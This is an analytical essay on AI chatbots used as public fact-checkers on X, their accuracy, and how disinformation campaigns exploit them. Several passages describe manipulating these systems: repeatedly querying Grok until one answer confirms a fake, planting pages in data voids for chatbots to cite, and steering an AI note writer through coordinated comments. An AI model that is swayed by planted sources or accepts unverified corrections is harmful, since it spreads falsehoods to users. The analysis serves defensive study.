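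*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month. Talking to a chatbot that could search Google improved their accuracy by 21% while they used it, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%. Someone who relies on an AI checker may therefore be no better at spotting the next fake alone, and so have more reason to ask again.

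### When the checker does the searching

An AI checker can follow the advice that people ignored by writing a neutral query, then several more, and reading the whole page of results within seconds. Elsweiler and colleagues simulated part of this by having a small language model write queries about 17 of the false articles. Queries based on the headline and first paragraph found slightly more reliable sites than queries based on the full text, with average NewsGuard scores of 95.3 and 94.1. The model tended to borrow more of an article's wording when it was given more of the text. The articles were over two years old by then and many of the worst pages had probably disappeared, so the difference could be larger for a newly published false article.

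The most reliable sites were often not at the top of the results. After a poor first query, the model did worse if it based its next query partly on the text of the top two pages. A checker that reads only the first few results about a planted fake could go further into the data void with every query.

An automated checker's mistakes would also reach more people. Human searchers choose different words, so even in the famine example many of them avoided the unreliable sites. He and colleagues found that their chatbot gave highly consistent verdicts on the same headline. If a checker relies on pages that someone planted for chatbots to cite, it may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

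When the checker finds nothing reliable, admitting this is better than guessing, but the wording can affect how much users believe the claim. ChatGPT's unsure answers, which often began by saying that the story was possible, made false headlines more believable. GPT-5.1 had to open with a clear label, and trust fell by about half a point or more when it called a false headline "unverifiable". For the hospital clip, the checker could say that it found no such report on the broadcaster's site and that the only pages repeating the story belong to a known propaganda network. It should also link to the ministry's figures, because a user left with only the phrase "twelve hospitals closure plan" may search for it next.

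## Observations of AI checkers in public use

Someone who doubts the hospital clip can reply to it with "@grok is this true?" Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers under the question, where other people reading the thread can see it. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) drew a 10% sample of such requests from January and February 2026 and found that the median answer arrived in 59 seconds.

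Mei, Wolfe and colleagues found in *Grok in the Wild* that Grok replied to about 62% of the posts that called on it between August and November 2025. X set stricter limits for free accounts than for paid ones, which may explain some of the missing replies. Users can also press a button on a post to read Grok's explanation privately in a chat window, but researchers outside the company can study only the public replies.

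Those replies usually give the reader little to check. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence. A user who wants to confirm an unsourced answer has to search for evidence, which carries risks when the story is new.

People ask Grok more questions during a crisis. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, found that mentions of the chatbot rose from a daily average of 1.27 million to 1.8 million on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. On 5 March, Musk encouraged users to fact-check any post with Grok.

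### How often the answers are right

The largest study of these requests, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), covers English-language fact-checking requests that X users made between February and September 2025 to Grok or to a similar bot run by the AI search company Perplexity. It counted 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Studies that used AI models to sort smaller samples by purpose found a larger share, about a fifth.

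The team has since revised the paper, and Wack and Warren give the main figures from the September 2026 version:

| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that professional fact-checkers also rated | 100 | 188 |
| Agreement between Grok and a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Agreement between Perplexity and a fact-checker | 57.7% | – |
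| Agreement between fact-checkers | 64.0% | 59.3% |

The revision changes the conclusion. In the February version, Grok agreed with a fact-checker significantly less often than another fact-checker did, with a gap of 9.5 points. In the September version, the gap is 1.4 points. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, because the newer one is for the model Grok-3 and the older one is for the bot's replies on X. Even in the February version, the Grok models that the researchers accessed through the API did about as well as the humans.

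But the fact-checkers disagreed with each other on about four posts in ten, so these percentages don't measure how often Grok was right. Many of the posts probably mixed fact with opinion or left something out. A plain forgery like the hospital clip should be easier to agree on, and checking it may also be a different kind of task. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 5% of the questions Grok answered were about whether a picture or video was authentic, while almost 90% were about a stated fact. Most of Operation Overload's fakes are videos, so an average over all requests is weak evidence of how well Grok checks them.

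The two bots also disagreed with each other. In the February version, they gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts both had assessed, and opposite ratings to 13.6%. Someone who dislikes one bot's answer therefore has a fair chance of getting one they prefer from the other.

Wack and Warren compared verdicts too, and found much more agreement. A search-based Perplexity model agreed with Grok on 84.2% of the posts that Grok had called true and 79.8% of those it had called false, excluding posts that Perplexity couldn't resolve. The sample contained only requests that seemed sincere. High agreement suggests that random mistakes are uncommon, but two systems that search the same web can be misled by the same planted page.

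Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which reading the bots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a verdict when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X, the people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. A public AI checker can acquire a partisan reputation, as human fact-checkers have.

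Users often ask about things that are true. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts in Wack and Warren's main sample and called 51.4% of them true, compared with 8% of the verdicts in a large collection of professional fact-checks. An AI checker that assumed every post it was asked about was false would be wrong about half the time. One that replied only to debunk would leave out confirmations, which had the most lasting benefit in the Olympics experiment.

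### Who sees a public reply

Most of Grok's replies reach few people. When Mei and colleagues checked the replies in their sample 48 hours after collecting them, half had 20 views or fewer. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that the median reply among 169,137 from the spring of 2025 got 44 views and no likes, reposts or further replies. About 80% of the requests in that sample were replies to other posts, so Grok's answers to them were at least two levels down in a thread.

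This weakens the case against public replies, at least for a fake that is already popular. If five people ask Grok about a video with two million views and each answer gets 20 views, the answers add at most 100 views to the total, nearly all from people who came through the video's own thread. For the hospital clip, which had two hundred viewers, 100 views would equal half the audience. Most of those people would probably have seen the clip first too, though a few might be followers of the people who asked.

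For the same reason, a public reply corrects few people. If a typical reply reaches 20 people, most of the hospital clip's 200 viewers never see it. In practice, a public reply is closer to a private answer than its place on the page suggests.

A few replies reach far more people than the median reply does. An answer near the top of a viral thread is more visible, and anyone can screenshot a verdict and post it separately, where its views aren't counted with those of the original reply. Attackers who get a useful answer have more reason to spread it than ordinary users, who usually move on after learning that a clip is fake.

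### Does tagging the bot lift the original post?

Nobody seems to have measured whether tagging Grok makes X show the questioned post to more people. X's published ranking code suggests that it might do so indirectly. A post's score depends on the predicted chance that the next viewer will reply, not on the number of replies it already has.

Fifty questions under the hospital clip would therefore help it only indirectly. The model might predict more replies when a thread is busy, or viewers who see an argument might join in. Suppose the questions raise the predicted chance of a reply from 1% to 2%. This adds 0.135 to the score with the old reply weight of 13.5, and 0.05 with the new weight of 5.0. Even the smaller gain is not trivial, because under the 2023 like weight of 0.5, a post would need a 10-percentage-point rise in the predicted chance of a like to match it.

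The timing of requests makes a large effect less likely. Bobek and colleagues found that users asked for verification a median of six hours after the post appeared, when many of these posts would already have reached most of their audience. However, an organised campaign could ask within minutes. Overload's accounts similarly send newsrooms a post soon after it goes up.

Popular posts attract more of everything, including Grok requests, so comparing posts that have many requests with posts that have few would not show whether the requests help spread a post. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, uses the number of requests to find notable posts. His public dashboard lists the posts that draw the most English-language requests to Grok, on the reasoning that many requests indicate either viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim. Journalists can find stories there, which also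 gives a disinformation campaign a reason to tag Grok under its own post. With enough accounts, it could get an obscure fake onto the list.

The 38% of requests that Grok leaves unanswered don't provide a natural experiment, because paying users are more likely to get an answer and the question stays under the post either way. To test whether public checks spread the posts being checked, X could hide both the question and the answer from everyone except the person who asked, for a random selection of posts, and then compare how many people later see those posts with how many see the others.

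### One fake video and 312 answers

People who ask Grok about a fake have already seen it, so a wrong verdict doesn't expose them to the claim, but it may persuade them that the claim is true. The verdict amplifies the claim when they pass it on and cite Grok's answer as confirmation.

The best-documented case is from the first days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates disinformation, describes it in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*. The researchers collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June, and classified nearly 130,000 as about the conflict. Almost half of those dealt with verification, such as whether a video was AI-generated or a claim was unconfirmed.

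An AI-generated video that appeared to show Tel Aviv's airport in ruins was viewed over 6.8 million times. The man who uploaded it insisted that it was real and challenged users to check it with Grok. When he tagged the chatbot himself, it called the video "likely fabricated". Users still went on to tag Grok 353 times, and it answered 312 times.

Grok's answers contradicted each other, sometimes within the same minute. In some, it denied that the airport had been destroyed, while in others it said the airport had been destroyed or placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. It said that "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" was written in the video, although the only words in it were "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Before a Community Note appeared, Grok said in 31% of its answers that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. It began citing the note within about a minute of its appearance and used it 67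 times to say that the video was fake, though it still occasionally called the footage real.

These wrong answers probably reached few people directly. If each of the 312 replies had 44 views, together they had fewer than 14,000, or about 0.2% of the video's total. Replies under such a popular post may well have had more views than that, but they can hardly explain the video's popularity.

The inconsistency is more useful to an attacker than the average error rate suggests. If each answer has a chance *q* of confirming a fake, and the answers vary independently, the chance of getting at least one confirmation from *n* requests is

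1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With *q* at 31%, an attacker who asks five times has an 84% chance of getting at least one confirmation, and one who asks ten times has a 98% chance. Even if the checker erred in only 5% of its answers, thirty requests would give him a 79% chance. He then screenshots the confirmation and ignores the other answers. He may also be able to remove them. Mei and colleagues spot-checked Grok replies that had disappeared from X and found that, in most cases, the user's question had disappeared too. If deleting a question also removes the answer, a campaign can leave only the verdicts it likes under a post.

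An AI checker could prevent this by using claim matching to recognise repeated claims and giving everyone the same verdict on each. But a mistaken first verdict would then reach every later user.

Real events can make the problem worse. DFRLab found a second AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv after a supposed Iranian strike. Grok said several times that the video appeared real, citing accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN about strikes on the city. The reports showed that such a scene was plausible but were not about this video. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, documented the same mistake a month earlier, when Grok matched footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia to news of Indian missile strikes on Pakistan. Grok even mentioned a sign in the footage reading "DUNKIN" as a reason for caution.

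Alt News also describes Grok revising an answer after a journalist said it had placed a road attack in the wrong city and gave it a police statement. That correction was true, but anyone can reply to Grok, and a checker that accepts corrections from strangers because they sound confident and supply a link could also accept false ones.

### Newer models

Chatbots have improved since the airport video, but recent tests still give conflicting results on how well they handle fakes. The most encouraging is the NPR and NewsGuard test that Huo reported, in which chatbots mostly debunked foreign falsehoods. Its 30 questions came from narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted and that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Some of the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse, so people who only search may get a poorer AI answer than people who open a chatbot.

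From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, just before publishing their own article on it. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, mostly about pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all accepted a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers, so an error rate can't be calculated.

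OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the models through programming interfaces instead of the products most people use. Google added that some of the models were out of date and that its current website consistently debunked the same claims. That retest came after Full Fact had published, when its articles were available for Gemini to find. OpenAI also pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of image files, so the models may not always have had access to the pictures they were assessing.

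The difference in timing could explain much of the gap between the two tests. Some of the NPR claims had been around for months, long enough for others to debunk them. Full Fact asked about fakes in the short period when they were circulating but had not yet been debunked. People most want an answer during that period, and a planted fake has the least competition then.

Full Fact asked the same questions again after its articles came out. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture now rejected it. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's articles to correct their answers about an AI-generated image of Earth supposedly from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models did not correct theirs. Grok also dropped a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly claimed that he was not the mayor.

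The newest results are better on settled subjects. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and assessed their answers to 22 of them, on topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. None of the chatbots repeated the main false claim behind the sensitive questions, but they gave outdated figures and sometimes changed their answers from one day to the next.

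The evidence a model receives seems to matter as much as the model. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. The models did better when they were given selected evidence. They had to match PolitiFact's ratings on a six-point scale, which is harder than telling true from false, but good evidence is likely to help with simpler verdicts too.

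Published debunks are one source of that evidence. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted how often Grok mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation, during the Iran war. The number rose from three on 27 February to 147 the next day and 214 the day after. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages. Many of the replies were about the missile strike on a girls' school in Minab. Some users claimed that genuine footage came from Afghanistan or Pakistan, but Factnameh had traced key footage to the school.

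The older advice on obscure myths does not consider that a fact-checker who stays silent to avoid spreading a claim also leaves AI checkers without a reliable page on it. An article that a fact-checking organisation posts on its site but doesn't promote could provide that page while attracting few human readers, as long as chatbots can read it. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

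### Pages planted for chatbots

Propagandists can publish for chatbots too. Since 2025, NewsGuard has tested whether chatbots repeat stories from the Pravda propaganda network. The Daily Declaration (2025) describes an example from NewsGuard's audit in which a user asked whether Donald Trump had ordered the closure of an American base in the Greek city of Alexandroupolis. The chatbot correctly said no, but linked to three Pravda articles that contained the false story.

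Other chatbots have repeated planted stories as fact. During the war of June 2025, a story spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. Six days after the story first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six said it was true. The public accounts of Grok and Perplexity on X also told users it was true, and Perplexity's account referred to "multiple credible reports".

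Planted pages could lead to such answers in two ways. Companies could train their models on the pages, so that the models learn the falsehood. Or the chatbot could search the web when a user asks, land in a data void and rely on whatever it finds. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) emphasises data voids and describes how Russia, China and Iran exploit them.

Speed is one way to tell the two explanations apart, because a model's search results change in the few days after a fact-check comes out, while its training doesn't. The cargo plane story reached six chatbots within six days, and several of the models that Full Fact tested began answering correctly soon after its articles appeared. Both fit the data void explanation better. The Gemini models that kept calling the Artemis image real show that a reliable page doesn't always help, perhaps because a model didn't search or because it relied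 on its own analysis of the picture.

For NewsGuard's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools on ten false pro-China claims. The tools repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to differences in the sources and systems the tools rely on in each language. Ten claims is a small sample, and a model may also reason less well in one language. But a shortage of reliable Mandarin pages would produce this pattern even if no one had tampered with the models.

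Euronews reported on a 2025 NewsGuard audit that found false information in about a third of chatbot answers. The chatbot from the French company Mistral had a rate of 37%, the same as the year before. The 24% rate in English from July 2026 may not show progress, because the claims tested were different and all concerned China. NewsGuard also chooses claims that it knows to be false and in circulation, so its rates measure how chatbots handle such claims, not how accurate their everyday answers are.

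Some audits combine errors that have different effects. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots refused to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal leaves the user without help, but it doesn't endorse the claim or link to a planted page. To measure amplification, an audit would need to report separately how often a chatbot confirms a falsehood, how often it declines to answer, and how often a correct answer links to the source of the lie.

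### Notes that AI systems write and users request

Community Notes are harder to exploit than Grok's replies, partly because a note appears only after contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful. A note is also attached to the misleading post, so it doesn't expose new people to the claim.

X displays only notes that call a post misleading, so it showed none of the 2,981 notes in Wack and Warren's sample that contributors wrote to vouch for posts. This rule leaves many true posts without support, but it also prevents a campaign from getting a note that confirms its fake, whereas Grok may well confirm it. A campaign that wants to discredit a genuine video has more to gain from notes. X displayed notes against about 1.6% of the posts that Grok judged true, although more than a third of those notes concerned context or details rather than the main claim.

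This process is slow and covers few posts. Only 3.3% of the posts in the sample had a displayed note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, which human contributors still rate. Indicator found that AI systems wrote an average of 11% of all helpful notes in December and about 18% in early January 2026.

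Contributors rated the bots' notes helpful about as often as human-written ones, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, but some bots did much better than others. One bot wrote about an event in September 2025 as if Trump's presidency had ended for good in 2021. Raters can catch a mistake like that, but they are less likely to notice that a note relies on a planted page unless they open the link and recognise the site.

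*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such writer, which show where an attacker might try to influence it. The system first reads the post's thread and top comments to see whether people think the post is a joke and whether they suggest what to check. It then searches the web and X for evidence, and returns nothing if it doesn't find enough. Reading the comments is sensible because users are often the first to recognise old footage, but a few organised accounts could use them to point the writer towards a chosen page, or to make a serious fake look like satire by pretending to find it funny. How often this would work is unknown.

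Organised requests could at least influence which posts get contributors' attention. X users can ask for a note on a post, and contributors can see that there is demand for one. Among 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about, Bobek and colleagues found 7,745 that also had requests for notes. These had 70,815 requests in total, or about nine each, an average that a campaign with a dozen accounts could match. However, requests can't make contributors write a note or agree on a verdict. Only 4.9% of all 69,157 posts received any note, and less than a fifth of the notes written became visible.

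Tagging Grok doesn't appear to have the same influence. After Bobek and colleagues allowed for a post's popularity, subject and other features, the number of Grok requests was not significantly related to whether users asked for a note or whether a helpful note appeared. Contributors apparently pay little attention to the replies.

Someone who wants to control the outcome has to influence the ratings, which requires accounts that have different rating histories but vote the same way. Mantzarlis reports one case where this succeeded. AI writers make the ratings even more important because they can write notes on far more posts than volunteers could, which gives people more notes to judge.

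Community Notes volunteers may be losing interest. Indicator describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who estimated how much activity Community Notes would have had if X had never introduced Grok. In the three months after the launch, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that estimate. If users ask Grok instead of writing or rating notes, Grok may lose some of its best evidence. Its answers about the airport video improved only after volunteers had agreed on a note it could cite.

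## A model of when checking leaves fewer people deceived

A published check changes the minds of some people who would have seen the fake anyway, but it also introduces the fake to others. A simple formula can combine these two effects. Its inputs are invented, so it is only an illustration, but it helps show which inputs determine whether a check leaves fewer people deceived.

Let N₀ be the number of people who will see the fake whether or not anyone checks it. The check reaches a share q of them and lowers the proportion who believe the fake from p₀ to p₁. Another N₁ people hear of the fake only through the check. A share f of this group sees just a fragment, such as a headline or a cropped picture, and a share e of those who see only a fragment come to believe the claim. The check then reduces the number of believers by

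N₀·q·(p₀ − p₁) − N₁·f·e

This assumes that people who read the full correction gain no false belief from it, as the experiments on standalone corrections suggest.

Suppose the check reaches 5% of the fake's audience and lowers belief among them from 20% to 10%. It also introduces the fake to 50,000 people, of whom 10% see only a fragment, and 2% of those believe it. That adds 100 believers however popular the fake is, while the number of believers removed grows with the fake's own audience:

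| People who see the fake anyway | Believers removed | Believers added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 100 | −90 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 million | 20,000 | 100 | 19,900 |

With these inputs, a check leaves fewer people deceived if, for every five people who hear of the fake only through the check, more than two others would have seen the fake anyway.

The hospital clip falls far short of that. It had 200 viewers, and its debunk had 40,000 readers, at least 39,800 of whom were new to the story. With the same f and e, the debunk adds about 80 believers. If 20% of the viewers believe the clip, that is only 40 people, so the debunk would do net harm even if it reached and convinced them all.

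However, N₀ includes people who have yet to see the clip. Suppose it will either stay at 200 viewers or reach 2 million, and that a debunk would again introduce it to 50,000 people. If the chance of reaching 2 million is about 1%, publishing immediately adds as many believers as it removes, on average. But the editor can wait and publish only if the clip starts to spread widely. Even if the delay halves the number of believers removed, waiting is better unless the chance is above about 2%. That fits the advice of Lewandowsky and colleagues to prepare a debunk of an obscure myth and hold it back, as long as somebody is monitoring the view count.

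### People who see only a fragment

Nobody has good estimates of e and f. The table gives the audience a fake needs before a check breaks even, with the other inputs unchanged:

| | e = 0.5% | e = 2% | e = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 10% | 5,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| f = 50% | 25,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| f = 90% | 45,000 | 180,000 | 1,800,000 |

The formula multiplies e and f, so doubling either has the same effect. But e is the more important unknown because it could plausibly vary more. It might be close to zero for a headline that begins with "Fake", but it could approach 20% for a cropped still that has lost its red cross, since the viewer sees much the same thing as people who saw the original fake.

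Measuring e is also harder than measuring f. A publisher can get a rough idea of f by comparing how often a headline appears in people's feeds with how often they open the article. Estimating e would take an experiment in which some people saw only the fragment and others saw nothing. Ecker and colleagues had a group that saw only the claim, but they measured average belief on a scale, which doesn't show how many people became believers.

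The break-even audience also depends on the check's reach. It would rise from 20,000 to 100,000 if the check reached 1% of the fake's audience instead of 5%.

### Private answers and public replies

A private answer sets N₁ to zero, so the model subtracts nothing. The benefit of each answer is small, though. If a correct answer lowers a person's chance of believing the fake from 20% to 10%, ten private answers leave one fewer believer on average. The benefit may be smaller still if people who ask are already sceptical.

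A public reply mostly reaches people who find it through the thread containing the fake. Suppose 20 people see a chatbot's reply and 16 of them would have seen the fake anyway. On average, the reply stops 1.6 people from believing the fake and leads fewer than 0.01 to believe it.

The benefit shrinks if the chatbot's reply also makes the platform show the fake to more people. In this example, someone who sees the fake has a 20% chance of believing it. Someone who first hears of it through the debunk has a 10% chance of seeing only a fragment and then a 2% chance of believing that, or 0.2% overall. One extra viewer of the fake therefore adds as many believers, on average, as 100 people who first hear of it from the debunk. Eight extra viewers would cancel the benefit of the reply.

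By the same reasoning, a check can do more good by shrinking the fake's audience than by persuading people. Slaughter and colleagues estimated that Community Notes reduced the total views of misleading posts by 5.5%. If a note had the same effect on a fake that would otherwise reach 4 million people, and each view came from a different person, 220,000 fewer people would see it and 44,000 fewer would believe it, compared with 20,000 fewer believers through persuasion in the example above.

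### Many fakes and few hours

So far, the model has assumed that checking takes no time or effort. Now suppose that a small team can complete ten checks a week and receives 20 sincere requests, so it can check half of them. An attacker then sends 180 requests about planted fakes, and the team can't tell these requests from the sincere ones. If it picks ten at random, on average only one will be sincere, and the share of sincere requests that it checks falls from 50% to 5%.

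Even a check that would leave 50 fewer people deceived is a poor use of a day if another day-long check would leave 5,000 fewer deceived.

Recognising the campaign's style helps a great deal, but dismissing each request still takes time. If two people each work 40 hours a week and need five minutes to dismiss a request, 960 planted requests would use up their week. Operation Overload's known average of 2.6 false requests a day is far below that.

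Making fakes and checking them are both getting cheaper, though. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched it for $0.0004. The price of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

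These are rough guides to the price of checking a video, because *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) used five benchmarks that cover mathematics, science and games of skill. The cheap fakes can also be convincing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that American adults recognise images from AI models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, close to chance, compared with 71% for early versions of the image generator Midjourney.

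Falling prices don't favour the checker if making a fake gets cheaper as fast as checking one. Suppose a fake costs ten cents to make and a dollar to check. An attacker with $100 makes 1,000 fakes, and checking them all costs $1,000. If both prices fall 13-fold, the same $100 pays for 13,000 fakes and $1,000 pays for 13,000 checks. The checker still has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. And if a person spends ten minutes reviewing each verdict, the reviews take nearly 2,200 hours instead of 167.

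Claim matching does change the ratio, because thirty versions of the hospital clip then need one investigation instead of thirty. It can also change the decision to publish. If each version has 1,000 viewers, an editor who considers them separately will find each version below the break-even audience of 20,000. Together they have up to 30,000 viewers, which is enough to justify a check if few people saw more than one version.

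A published verdict can still introduce people to the fake when checking is automated or uses claim matching. Suppose there are 1,000 fakes with 200 viewers each, and a post debunking one of them introduces it to 1,000 new people. With the earlier inputs, each post removes one believer and adds two. A human team with time to publish only ten such posts would leave ten more people deceived, while an AI checker that posted all 1,000 verdicts would leave 1,000 more. If the AI checker instead sent each verdict privately to one person who had asked, it would leave about 100 fewer people deceived than if it had checked nothing.

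### Attackers who learn the rule

If an editor turns the break-even point into a rule and publishes a debunk only when a fake has had 20,000 views, anyone who wants the debunk published can buy enough views to trigger it.

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, tested how easy this is by buying fake engagement on seven platforms, including X, TikTok and Facebook, between September and November 2025 (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*). According to PPC Land's *cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, about 252 euros bought more than 100,000 units of engagement from over 30,000 fake accounts, and four weeks later most of it was still active on most platforms. In an earlier experiment by the centre, 279 euros bought 114,061 units, of which 93,009 were views.

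At either of those average prices, 20,000 units cost about 50 euros. An editor who trusts the count expects the debunk to remove as many believers as it adds, but if the fake really has 1,000 viewers, the debunk removes five and adds 100.

An attacker who wants people to believe the fake can exploit the same rule in the opposite way, by splitting the audience among many versions and keeping each below 20,000 views. Adding up the views of all versions would defeat that tactic but would not address bought views.

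User reports are open to the same abuse. *Leveraging the Crowd to Detect and Reduce the Spread of Fake News* (Kim, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) presents Curb, an algorithm that decides which stories a platform should send to fact-checkers, and when. Waiting gives more users time to flag a story, which produces better evidence, but more people see the story in the meantime. Curb uses the flags to estimate how quickly a story is exposing people to misinformation, and the best intensity of checking is proportional to that estimate.

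Each viewer adds to the estimate roughly the probability that the story is false, given whether that viewer flagged it. Suppose that probability is 50% for a viewer who flags the story and 1% for one who doesn't. If 10,000 people see a story in an hour and 100 flag it, the estimate is 50 + 99 = 149 misinformed people. Adding 300 fake accounts that all flag it raises the estimate to 299. An attacker could thus double the priority of an obscure fake, or of a true story he wants fact-checkers to waste time on. Kim and colleagues also assume that a check only reduces exposure to misinformation, which makes sense for a label on the post but less so for an article about it.

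*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an inspector can carry out only a limited number of audits and people choose what to report with the audits in mind. If that number is below a threshold that grows with the number of people, everyone reports whatever benefits them most. Applied to a tipline that asks users to mark urgent claims, this suggests that every sender will mark every claim as urgent if the fact-checkers rarely check whether it is. An attacker who opens more accounts makes the shortage of audits worse. The comparison is imperfect, because audits deter people who lose something when caught, and somebody writing from a throwaway Gmail address loses almost nothing.

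If attackers can learn any fixed rule, some randomness may help. *Defending Elections Against Malicious Spread of Misinformation* (Wilder and Vorobeychik, 2018) models an attacker who spreads a false story through a limited number of channels, and a defender who can label or answer it on a limited number. The attacker wants as many voters as possible to switch candidates, and the defender wants to prevent this.

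Suppose a defender can fully protect only one of two channels, one with 3,000 voters who would switch and the other with 1,000. If she always protects the larger, the attacker uses the smaller and wins 1,000 votes. If she protects the larger with a probability of 75% and the smaller with 25%, he wins 750 on average whichever he chooses. Wilder and Vorobeychik found efficient ways to approximate the best strategy with many channels. In their model, the defender can do nearly as well as theory allows even without knowing which candidate each voter prefers.

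A fact-checking team that always takes the most popular claims similarly lets attackers predict which claims it will ignore. Choosing some less popular ones at random would remove that certainty. But the attacker in Wilder and Vorobeychik's model wants to avoid the defender, whereas the senders of Overload's emails seem to want fact-checkers to choose their fakes. Random selection makes their success less certain, but they can send more requests because each one costs them almost nothing. For these senders, what happens after an investigation matters more, and editors who choose claims to investigate at random can still decide which findings to publish.

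### Published models of rumours

Economists and mathematicians have also modelled how fact-checking affects the spread of false stories over time, which the net-gain formula leaves out. In *A Stochastic ISCS Markov Model for Fake News Propagation* (2026), each person spreading a fake passes it to others unless a checker stops that person first. If each spreader creates, on average, no more than one new spreader, the fake eventually dies out. If 1% of the population are checkers, someone who meets 20 people has an 18% chance of meeting a checker, rising to 63% for someone who meets 100. So a few checkers can have a large effect on well-connected spreaders.

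The choice of checkers also matters. *Spatial Games of Fake News* (2022), a simulation study that used real Twitter connections, found that choosing fact-checkers deliberately could achieve the same success with as few as a fifth of the checkers, though this depended on the network. In both models, checkers act on people who are already spreading or seeing the fake, so neither model shows much about the effect of a debunk that reaches a new audience.

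*Debunking Rumors in Networks* (Merlino, Pin and Tabasso, 2020) comes closer to that problem with a model in which a true message and a rumour spread through conversation. Half the population is inclined to believe the truth and half the rumour. People who hear either message decide how much effort to put into verifying it, and those who fail to find the answer follow their inclination. Because verification takes effort, some people always fail, and the rumour survives as long as the truth is circulating.

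A person inclined towards the rumour can therefore come to believe it after hearing only the truth, because the true message reveals that the matter is disputed. A fragment has a similar effect in the net-gain formula. This reaction may be realistic in a political quarrel where people have already taken sides, but fewer people are already inclined to believe that twelve hospitals are closing.

Merlino and colleagues measure success by the number of people who believe the truth for each person who believes the rumour. Let h be the chance that people successfully verify a message that contradicts their inclination, ℓ the chance for a message that agrees with it, and β the share of conversations that people have with others of the same inclination. The ratio is then

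(1 + h)/(1 − h) − 2β(h − ℓ)/(1 − h)

If h is 50%, ℓ is 20% and β is 60%, there are about 2.3 believers in the truth for every believer in the rumour. More conversation doesn't change this ratio, because it spreads both messages equally. A short information campaign doesn't change it in the long run either, but making verification easier improves it. Merlino and colleagues therefore prefer links to evidence over a bare "disputed" flag.

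But the ratio is a poor measure of the harm done by publicising an obscure fake. With the same numbers, if the share of people who have heard of the dispute rises from 20% to 80%, the share who believe the rumour rises from 6% to 24%, while the ratio stays the same. The model also leaves out attackers who keep producing new rumours, as Merlino and colleagues acknowledge. They do show that communication can crowd out verification if both compete for the same limited time, and a flood of planted fakes has a similar effect on a newsroom.

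A limited checking budget can also do harm by making users less careful. In *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)*, Danenberg and Fudenberg (2024) modelled users who like to share true and interesting stories but find it tiring to look for signs of falsehood. These users look harder when false stories are more convincing. When the platform labels only a few false stories, they look less carefully at the rest (the implied truth effect), so the platform may do better with no labels.

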